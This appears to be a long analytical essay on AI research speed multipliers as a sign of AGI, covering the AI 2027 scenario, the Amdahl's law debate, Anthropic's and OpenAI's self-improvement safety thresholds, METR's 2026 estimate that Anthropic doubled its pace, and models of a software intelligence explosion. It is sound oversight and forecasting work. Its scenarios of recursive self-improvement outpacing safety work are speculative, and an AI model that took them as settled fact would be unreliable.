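Kokotajlo and Lifland's intervals overlap, running from 3.4x to 10x for the superhuman coder and from 8x to 139x for the superhuman AI researcher. If a laboratory announced a multiplier of 9, that would be compatible with an AI that can replace only the coders and with one that can replace the whole research staff, and you couldn't use the table to determine which. You'd also need to know how likely each kind of AI is in the first place, and what else could have produced the speed-up.

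In AI 2027, even a 10x multiplier falls short of full automation of AI R&D. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, though it isn't yet a superhuman coder and has worse research taste than three quarters of the company's scientists. By June the multiplier is 10 and most of the staff can't usefully contribute, but removing all the people would still halve the pace of research.

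In July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee and very useful for many kinds of remote work. The multiplier is then somewhere between its June value of 10x and its August value of 25x, but the announcement does not depend on it passing a particular value.

The supplement's multiplier is also hard to apply to real companies, because it assumes a fixed human staff and fixed computing power taken from a fictional company, and no outside evaluator can observe either. METR's twofold figure for Anthropic isn't a multiplier of this kind.

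Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks that one observed speed-up would be very informative. AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, *AI Futures Model*, relies heavily on METR's measurements of time horizons, meaning how long a coding task can take a human before AI usually fails at it. Kokotajlo writes there that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if good measurements of this existed for every six months. He guesses that by the time highly autonomous agents make coding 10 or 100 times faster, their research taste will be improving significantly too. With his settings, the model has AI matching the median AI company researcher's taste at about the time coding labour becomes ten times faster, in May 2030. This is a predictor reading, and it relies on coding and taste improving together.

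### Amdahl's law

There is one argument for reasoning backwards that doesn't depend on anybody's survey. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes. If 90% of the work goes 50 times faster, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of the original time, so it goes about 8.5 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the remaining 10% would take as long as before, so the speed-up could never exceed 10x. The hypothetical laboratory's 1.8x came from the same calculation with p = 0.5 and s = 10.

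The law also implies a limit on how much work can continue at its old speed for a given overall speed-up. At 25x, the limit is 4% of the old work, or about an hour and a half of a forty-hour week. It falls to less than ten minutes at 250x and just over one minute at 2,000x. An AI that left so little for people to do would have to be good at nearly everything researchers do.

This is the main criticism in Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He argued that besides designing and running experiments, people developing a model also collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and that new kinds of work keep appearing as models become more complex. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. In the comments he imagined 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but little help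 with the other ten, those ten still make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can't go more than 100 times faster. He described a speed-up of 2,000x as "pricing to perfection".

The law also limits the multiplier at the bottom of the ladder. If coding becomes 100 times faster and nothing else changes, the work as a whole speeds up 5x only if coding was originally about 81% of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland get to 5x by assuming that the company changes how it works, and they don't claim that coding made up that much of the work.

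### Two ways around the law

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but a research company can reorganise its work around whatever has become fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a company whose most important team normally gets 20% of its computing power. Giving that team all of the computing power might make its project only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit half idle while people wrote the next experiment. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment is ready almost immediately, so the project could go about five times faster.

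They also point out that better choices can make up for slow work. Suppose implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. By Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace of research. But if AI picks experiments that are each three times as valuable, the company makes three times as much progress from the same number of experiments.

Newman thought this example was too simple because it treats progress as the product of two factors, while real research has many parts that don't compensate for each other so neatly. He added that choosing excellent experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire well after it learns to implement them. That seems right, and it weakens the example as a defence of the lower rungs, though much less so for the higher ones.

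The other reply is that AI will take over the remaining tasks too. Greenblatt argued in the comments that each rung refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher must beat human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold up the work. Another reply was that if AI merely matches people at Newman's ten stubborn activities but works 30 times faster, the limit on the speedup rises from 100x to 3,000x. Newman answered that speed doesn't help where the AI lacks the skill, since a vast number of fast AIs that choose bad experiments might achieve nothing. By Greenblatt's interpretation, however, such AIs wouldn't count as superhuman researchers.

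Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each rung. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean somebody with that job title, but Greenblatt thought such an AI would probably have to match top human experts at basically everything except vision.

After the concession, the disagreement was about how long the rungs would take to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher is nearly superhuman at everything, then somebody has to build an AI that capable without a superhuman AI researcher's help. Because of an argument from Lifland, Newman came to see even the superhuman coder as close to AGI. Coding projects that take people months are often vague, and it's hard to check halfway through whether the work is on track. An AI that can handle them has probably learned to cope with the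 messy work that other jobs involve.

These replies have opposite implications for whether a large multiplier proves that AGI has arrived. If reaching 25x requires automating nearly every task, 25x is strong evidence of a very general AI, as the sufficiency reading requires. If companies can reach 25x by reorganising research around what AI does well, a narrower system might be enough, as in Greenblatt's example of the two lines of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland use both replies, but they agree that automating AI research takes broad abilities that would carry over to other fields.

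Neither reply removes the limit on computing power. One participant in the thread argued that AIs with a 1,000x multiplier would be working at 100 times human speed, so any objection to that multiplier has to be about the computing power for experiments, not tasks left to people. The same participant thought the scenario's multipliers were too high, but also that people would need less time between rungs than the supplement assumes. Newman still found speed-ups of this size hard to believe, and said this might be a failure of his intuition.

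### From superhuman coder to automated coder

The December 2025 update from the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the "automated coder" as the main milestone for coding. An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power, but it doesn't need to be the equivalent of 30 copies of every coder working at 30 times the speed. The update kept the superhuman AI researcher but relaxed its definition in a similar way. This AI has to match the company's best researchers and make all the human ones obsolete, but it no longer needs the 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers.

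A new milestone, the "top-human-expert-dominating AI" or TED-AI, sits above it alongside the superintelligent AI researcher and closely resembles Greenblatt's TEDAI. Under the model's definition, a TED-AI placed in today's economy could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

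Research speed, now called "AI R&D uplift", determines how quickly the model moves from one milestone to the next. AI speeds up research a little even before the automated coder arrives, which brings that milestone forward. Automated coding then speeds up experiments, as far as computing power allows, and faster research improves the AI's research taste until it matches the best human researcher's. After that, people no longer contribute, and the pace depends mostly on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The model calculates the uplift at each point from coding ability, taste and computing power, whereas the 2025 supplement guessed one multiplier for each rung.

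In this model, AI research is fully automated before AI becomes a TED-AI, so even full automation doesn't by itself amount to expert-level ability at everything. Any argument from a research multiplier to AGI depends on the step from research ability to general ability, which the authors say is "very rough" in their model.

The authors don't single out any milestone as AGI. They have largely abandoned the term and use it only loosely, for the whole group of milestones. TED-AI is the closest to the definitions given earlier, particularly METR's. The automated coder is much further from them, because it only has to replace one kind of worker at one kind of company.

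### How the scenario's pace has held up

The new model by Lifland and his co-authors forecast a much later superhuman coder than their old one. With Lifland's median settings, the version of the old model closest to the scenario gave January 2027, and the new model gave December 2031. They attributed only about 0.6 years of this roughly five-year difference to AI improving more slowly than they had expected, as measured by the length of coding tasks it could complete 80% of the time. They noted that this measure left out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success level.

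Most of the delay came from changes to the model itself. The largest change, to the multiplier, added about two years. In the old model, permanently doubling the pace of research also permanently doubled the pace of software improvement. But researchers who work twice as fast also use up the easy discoveries twice as fast, so the gain shrinks. The authors also concluded that AI short of a superhuman coder would speed up research less than they had thought, partly because they found a bug in how the old model estimated those early speed-ups. Slower growth in staff and computing power added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need.

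Kokotajlo's expectations changed less than these figures suggest. He wrote in December 2025 that he still expected basically the events of AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer, and with no company as far ahead as the scenario's OpenBrain. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder.

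Later estimates partly match the scenario's multipliers. The scenario gives a multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast if algorithms account for half of it. Greenblatt's estimate for 2026 was slightly lower, at 1.15 to 1.2. For January 2027, the scenario has Agent-2 tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, which would double the overall pace. Two months before that date, METR published its finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. This would put Anthropic roughly level with the fictional OpenBrain, but only if AI caused the whole speed-up and the doubling extends beyond tasks that a program can grade.

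## Company safety thresholds: twofold at Anthropic, fivefold at OpenAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the AI capabilities that the company considers dangerous enough to need special precautions. One is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that AI causes roughly two years of progress to happen in one. Anthropic set this twofold threshold before METR measured a doubling at the company.

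When Anthropic first defined this threshold in October 2024, it measured progress in effective compute, the computing power that a developer using older methods would need to train an equally capable model. It estimated that the effective compute behind the world's best model had grown about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024. Two years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly a thousand, so a thousandfold gain within one year would meet the threshold. Effective compute grows with better chips as well as better algorithms, so doubling its growth rate is harder than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress alone.

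The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, so a company that doubled its pace by buying far more chips wouldn't cross it, though it would face many of the same dangers. Anthropic worries that if AI speeds up its own development, safety work will have less time to catch up with each new model. Chan and Huamani report that McCandlish, responding to METR, made the more general point that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

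Under the 2025 policy, a model that crossed the threshold required security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing it. The February 2026 rewrite made published risk reports central and dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. Crossing the threshold now doesn't by itself stop training. In practice, it mainly means that Anthropic can no longer call the risk from automated research low on the grounds that research isn't going that fast, and has to explain why its precautions are good enough at the higher speed.

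The thresholds don't depend on whether the AI is general. A model that was excellent at AI research could cross one even if it was very bad at law. A model that matched the median professional at everything might still fall short if a shortage of chips limited the pace of research.

### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*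 (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, says the company seemed less confident in that rating than before, because the models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Once every new model passes those tests, they can't show how close the next one is to a threshold.

There was also a private version of the report, which METR got to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in this version was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97x on one of the company's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development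 amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR seems right about this. Nobody can measure the pace of research to within a few percent, so an estimate of 1.97 gives almost no reason to think the true figure is below 2 rather than above it. "Not yet" was technically compatible with Anthropic's central estimate, but it suggested that the threshold was further away than the private figures indicated.

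The next estimates came in system cards, which describe a company's tests of a new model. On 1 September, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low because the model was still well below the company's own researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". Later that month, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better versions of itself). The card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7x.

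METR published an estimate of about 2x on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that, based on her reading of their findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". Four days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded in its system card that the model had not met the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses that decision under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, based on models it expected to have in the future.

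| Date in 2026 | Where the estimate appeared | Pace, or verdict on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | "not yet" 2x |
| August | Private version of the same report | just under 2x |
| September | Card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5x |
| By early November | Card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7x |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | about 2x, perhaps 1.3x to 3x |
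| 9 November | Card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model doesn't meet it |
| 10 November | Anthropic's IPO filing | met, on expected future models |

People quote two different comparisons as "the speed-up", so the drop from August to September doesn't mean that research slowed down. In August Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI. The 1.7x and METR's figure come from comparing the company's recent progress with its earlier progress.

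The last two rows don't necessarily contradict each other, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns models that Anthropic hadn't finished. Research speed depends on a company's staff, its chips and all of its AI systems, including unreleased ones. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Mowshowitz points out that somebody who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A company that checks its threshold one released model at a time can therefore be past it for months before any check shows this.

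Anthropic had conflicting incentives at the time. It had filed its public prospectus on 26 October for a listing that could value it at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", the company's term for AI improving AI, as the core of the business plan it offered to investors, along with a warning that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this. Investors might welcome news that the loop was closing, but regulators might react differently, especially after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

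### How METR arrived at two

METR had better access for this study than outside evaluators usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. The evaluators held about 15 interviews with key employees, under an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcounts, the amount of code teams merged, spending on AI agents, and internal records of AI's autonomous contributions to research. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

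The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the best score had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19. The phrase "two years of progress in one" comes from this comparison of rates.

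METR's estimate of how much the pace had increased ranged from 1.1x (almost no change) to 2.9x (nearly triple) across alternative methods of analysis. The confidence interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred method. The 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card differs from METR's 1.9x mainly because METR had data on newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

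Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. First, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that the company was improving faster before October 2025 than the index suggested and that part of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Second, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving. Which explanation is right matters a lot for the threshold, because 1.4x is well short of it.

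METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The scale is also somewhat arbitrary, because a point on a capabilities index doesn't represent a fixed amount of research. If ten points near the top take less work than ten points lower down, scores can accelerate even when researchers work at the same pace.

METR's staff combined this measurement with the interviews and non-public evidence. Most of those who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that not everybody on the team agreed. The estimate of about 2x is therefore a judgment informed by the measured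 1.9x, and its range is wider on both sides than the measurement's interval.

METR's figure also applies only to well-specified tasks, where AI is most useful as a worker. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude could already match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was much weaker at choosing goals. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to train models on, because a program can grade thousands of attempts. So Anthropic may have doubled its pace on the kind of ability that its methods improve best. In the shadow evaluations, the agents that tried to write whole conference papers handled the well-specified parts competently, but reviewers rejected the papers because of the other parts. METR's figure doesn't measure whether AI is also improving twice as fast at work that is less well specified.

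### How much of the doubling comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold requires AI to be the cause of the acceleration, and this was harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

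Taken literally, 80% of a doubling gives AI a multiplier of about 1.7, slightly less than a doubling. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase. Without it, Anthropic would now be going at 1.2, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. For AI alone to double the pace under the same 80% split, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one.

But the old pace already included some help from AI, and this pushes the figure back up. Suppose AI was making research 1.2 times as fast before October 2025. Research without any AI would then have gone at 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 in the earlier period and would go at about 1.03 now, which makes the present multiplier about 1.9. Depending on a share that METR guessed and a baseline that nobody measured, Anthropic is either somewhat short of its threshold or almost exactly on it. Cotra's verdict and Anthropic's "not yet" are both defensible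 on these numbers. (Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2 is easier to defend than its wording in August, since a single model can be responsible for only part of the total.)

Readers outside the two organisations can't settle the matter, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The full version was about 100 pages long. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they did. Anthropic said it made the cuts because the information could help other developers speed up. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought it worse to hand out "a roadmap for others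 to go faster".

The dilemma is real, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would also show others how to do it. But the public then has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, about which its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks METR made only the part of its argument that it was allowed to make public, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but readers can't count evidence they haven't seen as support for any particular number.

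### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people who used its most capable internal model in October reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into the same gain for the whole company.

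The two figures differ for several reasons, even if everybody answered honestly. The 12x describes a single month of work with the newest model, while the 1.9x describes a whole year, for most of which the staff had weaker models. The 12x also covers only people who used the best model, and they presumably used it where it helped most.

Poll answers also depend on what respondents take "productive" to mean. Greenblatt suggests a demanding test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written when the reported figure was 4x. If AI multiplies labour by four, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but every technical employee getting four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Few people make this comparison when they answer a poll. They are more likely to think of a task that took an afternoon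 instead of two weeks, though they might never have attempted it without AI because it wasn't worth two weeks.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of AI use that measured the speed of work separately from its value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4x to 2x across different versions of the question. METR had expected such a gap. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt even the lower figures, but the direction is at least plausible.

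Averaging self-reported speed-ups can also mislead. The LessWrong user wunan noted that in an earlier Anthropic system card, heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x but a mean of more than 3x. A few very high answers can raise the mean this way, and an average of people's estimates of their own speed-ups doesn't measure how much the whole company's research has sped up.

Even a true labour multiplier of 12 might only double progress. If labour and computing power matter equally and algorithms account for half of all progress, as assumed for the hypothetical laboratory, algorithms would improve √12 ≈ 3.5 times as fast and capabilities about 2.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula for overall progress, which includes a 25% tax, gives 4.3x. So the polls and the measurement could both be right, but only if computing power is a severe constraint.

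Anthropic's code output is a more objective clue. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, accepts that eight times the code isn't eight times the research, but finds that every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple version, research depends equally on code and on everything else. If everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the research. Applied to the hypothetical laboratory, this gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3x.

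Kwa's conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025 and on code being no wordier. These are strong assumptions for AI-written code, and not all of his colleagues at METR agree with him. Still, his method has the advantage of not relying on people's own sense of how fast they work.

METR had objected to this kind of evidence before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey gave little information about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. The survey had supported a reassuring conclusion, so METR's doubts about self-reports count against reassuring claims as well as claims of rapid progress. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking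 that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which METR later reported had happened. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including the survey.

### When developers felt faster and were slower

METR's scepticism about self-reports goes back to an experiment it ran in the first half of 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

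The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than anything Anthropic's staff had in 2026. They also knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. The gap between how fast they felt they worked and their measured speed is the more lasting result. Waiting for an AI to finish is less tiring than writing code, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

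In February, METR (2026) reported new data on how much AI speeds up developers. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less, although the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helps most.

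A randomised trial is the best way to correct people's impressions, but it needs participants willing to work without AI, and they become rarer as AI gets more useful. A laboratory is even less likely to take AI away from half of its researchers for several months. METR therefore had to compare Anthropic with its own past, so the result also includes the effects of any other changes at the company during that year.

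### OpenAI's fifth of the time

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets "High" and "Critical" levels for each of several dangerous capabilities, including AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

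The High level contains no multiplier, but it describes an amount of labour. Giving each researcher one capable assistant would roughly double the research workforce but less than double the research done, because the assistants need instructions and compete for the same chips. Doubling the workforce also differs from Greenblatt's labour multiplier. Adding a second worker is less useful than making the first twice as fast, because two people can't do the two halves of a long chain of reasoning at the same time.

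OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research, and a model can meet it in either of two ways. One is to be an AI agent that is superhuman at a research scientist's job. The other is to cause a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and an equivalent step would have to take only about four weeks. A model at the High threshold requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

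The two companies' lines differ in more than the number:

| | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | about 2x | 5x |
| What speeds up | overall AI progress, because of AI | the time to make one generation's progress |
| Earlier pace for comparison | 2018–2024 in the original definition | 2024 |
| Has to last | a year's worth of progress | several months |
| Other way to reach it | | an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist |

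METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.3x to 3x, is entirely below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. At that speed, OpenAI would be well short of Critical by this measure, while Anthropic is at or near its own threshold. The companies could agree on the facts and still set different thresholds, because Anthropic picked a speed at which it thinks progress becomes hard to keep up with, and OpenAI picked one at which it thinks people no longer take part in the research.

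OpenAI's rule treats a lasting fivefold speed-up as a sign of full automation, which may be wrong. By Amdahl's law, a job can go five times faster while up to 20% of the original work, or one day in a five-day week, still goes at its old speed. If that day is spent deciding what to research, the company has automated most of its research but not the part that METR's interviewees and the reviewers of the shadow evaluations found AI to be worst at. This hardly matters for a safety precaution, where an early warning may even be useful, but a fivefold speed-up doesn't show that AI has replaced every human researcher.

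The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is also "making strong progress" towards its March 2028 target for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. AI research is a tiny part of the "most economically valuable work" covered by the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The company could meet its target and still have to show that the same system can do accounting, nursing and sales, or can quickly build one that does. OpenAI therefore has separate standards for a dangerous speed of research, for the automated researcher it hopes to build and for AGI, and it could meet any one of them without meeting the others.

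### A doubled pace and the three readings

If METR's estimate is right, AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of research. Anyone who holds the identity reading with a multiplier of two would then have to say that AGI arrived in 2026, even though Anthropic's researchers still chose the experiments and its models still couldn't make the most important contributions to training on their own. Raising the multiplier to five would delay that conclusion without justifying it any better. Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds because they were worried about different things, and neither company offers its threshold as a definition of AGI.

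A twofold speedup is not sufficient for AGI, at least if AGI means expert-level ability across most cognitive work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. Research can double in speed this way because people can still do half of the old work at its old speed. METR also studied Anthropic's unreleased models and still described them as assistants, which weakens the objection that those models may be more general than outsiders know. METR's finding is much weaker evidence about larger multipliers, which leave people far less of their old work.

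An AI R&D speed multiplier is more clearly insufficient for transformative AI. Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that AI will change the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet". That would easily satisfy Karnofsky's definition, but it is a forecast, and the measured doubling took place inside one company, on benchmarks.

A speed multiplier can still be read as a predictor of AGI, and METR's finding gives that reading some support. A faster pace brings later milestones on the same path closer, and how much closer depends on where in METR's range the true speed-up lies. If AGI was six years away at the old pace, it is about four and a half years away at 1.3x, three at 2x and two at 3x, provided that the speed-up stays constant. METR saw a significant risk that the speed-up would grow, though it wasn't confident that it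 had found all the bottlenecks.

These dates also assume that progress on well-specified tasks is progress towards AGI. If the missing abilities are mostly judgment and choosing goals, and these improve no faster than before, AGI could still take close to six years. An index of gradable tasks would keep rising twice as fast either way.

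## Whether a research speed-up sustains itself

A laboratory that doubles its pace might stay at the new pace, or the better AI it builds might speed it up again. A multiplier measured at a single moment is the same in both cases. The predictor reading, that a high multiplier means AGI will follow soon, holds only if the speed keeps rising or stays high for long enough, and how long that is depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI is forty years away at the old pace, it is still twenty years away at a steady doubled pace, and would arrive soon only if research accelerated further.

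Tom Davidson, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, illustrated the difference with an example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI system that can do all of a researcher's work takes three months to write three papers, and the ideas in them halve the cost of running it, so the laboratory can run two copies on the same chips. The easiest ideas are gone, so the next halving takes more than three papers. If it takes four, the two copies finish in two months, and progress has accelerated even though research got harder. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress is slowing down. Progress accelerates as long as each halving takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

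### How many doublings a doubling buys

Researchers usually summarise this with a parameter called r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input (all the research work done so far) doubles. Software here means algorithms, data, fine-tuning and every other source of AI progress except additional computing power. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

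Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. Then:

1. Doubling software once requires multiplying cumulative input by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. Each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce.
3. Time is work divided by workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

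If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. Davidson's two cases correspond to r values of about 2.4 and 0.7.

This derivation assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, are much more cautious in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and share the same chips, so in the paper's median case, doubling the workforce makes research only about 23% faster. The two ratios then become 0.97 and 1.05. Whether progress accelerates still depends only on whether r is above 1, but the acceleration is much gentler. After ten doublings at r = 1.2, progress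 would be 1.4 times as fast as at the start, rather than 3.2 times.

### One measurement and five adjustments

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They start from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that r is about 1.4 for the efficiency of training computer-vision models. They double this because more efficient training also produces smarter models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. Then they lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because some past discoveries depended on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse by 2030.

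Each adjustment is reasonable, but most are far larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The range reflects this, and Davidson and Houlden give only about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially, after full automation.

The acceleration would also end once software reached its limits. They estimate that software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient after full automation before that happens, which is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. A person's learning up to the age of about 30 takes perhaps 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10^28, so matching human efficiency would be a roughly 10,000-fold improvement. The rest of the estimate comes from guesses about how far human learning is from ideal. For example, people see relatively little data, and most of it has nothing to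 do with their job.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or less than two years' worth of progress, so progress accelerates only briefly. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation gives the company 30 copies of each researcher, thinking 30 times as fast, and that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold software speed-up would produce four years of overall progress per year, even with no new chips.

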